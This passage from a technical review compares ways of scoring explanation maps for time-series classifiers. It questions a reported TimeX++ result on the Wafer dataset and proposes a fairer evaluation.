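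The second study by Baer and colleagues used artificial series to separate these possibilities. Each series had 150 steps of noise and one inserted pattern: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend. In half of the eight datasets the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other half it was twice as long. Explanations identified the pattern's cells better in class 1 on seven of the datasets, but the removal test gave better scores to class 0 on six of them. Within each class and dataset, the correlation between the two kinds of score was between −0.18 and 0.29.

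A good removal score is therefore weak evidence that a map marks the inserted pattern, and vice versa. Neither test is automatically the right one. For example, a classifier can recognise a raised level from its edges alone, and an explanation that marks only the edges would then be correct but miss most of the known cells. The results also show that averages can hide large differences between classes. Jang and colleagues report CPD only as an average over all series, so their tables don't show whether IG's lead holds in every class.

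### The conflict over Wafer

*TimeX++* and Jang and colleagues report opposite results for the TimeX++ method on Wafer. *TimeX++* reports that removing the 10% of cells the method ranks highest lowers a transformer's AUROC from almost 1 to 0.40. Jang and colleagues removed the top 10% from a GRU's input and measured a CPD of 0.000, with an error of 0.000. Each series has 152 steps, so about 15 successive removals left the GRU's output practically unchanged.

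The difference between AUROC and CPD cannot explain this. With two classes, CPD is at least twice the net change in probability. If only one series in ten is faulty, and removing cells lowers the probability of a fault by 0.9 in those series and changes nothing in the others, the average CPD would still be at least 0.18.

The GRU does respond to missing cells, since IG reaches 0.500 and TIMING 0.674 on the same classifier. Differences between classes could lower TimeX++'s average, but they would affect the other methods too. TimeX++ may also have chosen cells that were already close to zero, whose importance the test could not detect. Filling the cells with averages instead would not help, since every method in this comparison has the same CPD on Wafer with either filling. But this explanation would require nearly all 15 cells to be close to zero in nearly every series.

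A failure in training seems more likely. If the generator gives every cell almost the same keep probability, the order of removal may depend on how the software breaks ties, for example by starting with the first time step. A GRU processes the series in order and may retain little information from the first steps when it makes its prediction. Removing them could then have no effect on any series, which would also explain the error of zero across five repetitions. This is a guess, but plotting the keep probabilities for a few wafers would check it.

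The Wafer result is therefore poor evidence of how well a properly trained TimeX++ works. IG's lead doesn't depend on that result, since TimeX++ also trails on the other five datasets and, on MIMIC-III, with all three types of classifier. But Jang and colleagues ran all these comparisons themselves, so uneven tuning may have favoured the new method, as in the tests with known cells. A fairer test would use generators trained by their original developers and score the generators' maps and IG's on the same classifiers. It would also try several ways of filling the removed cells, include a random map for comparison and report results separately for each class.
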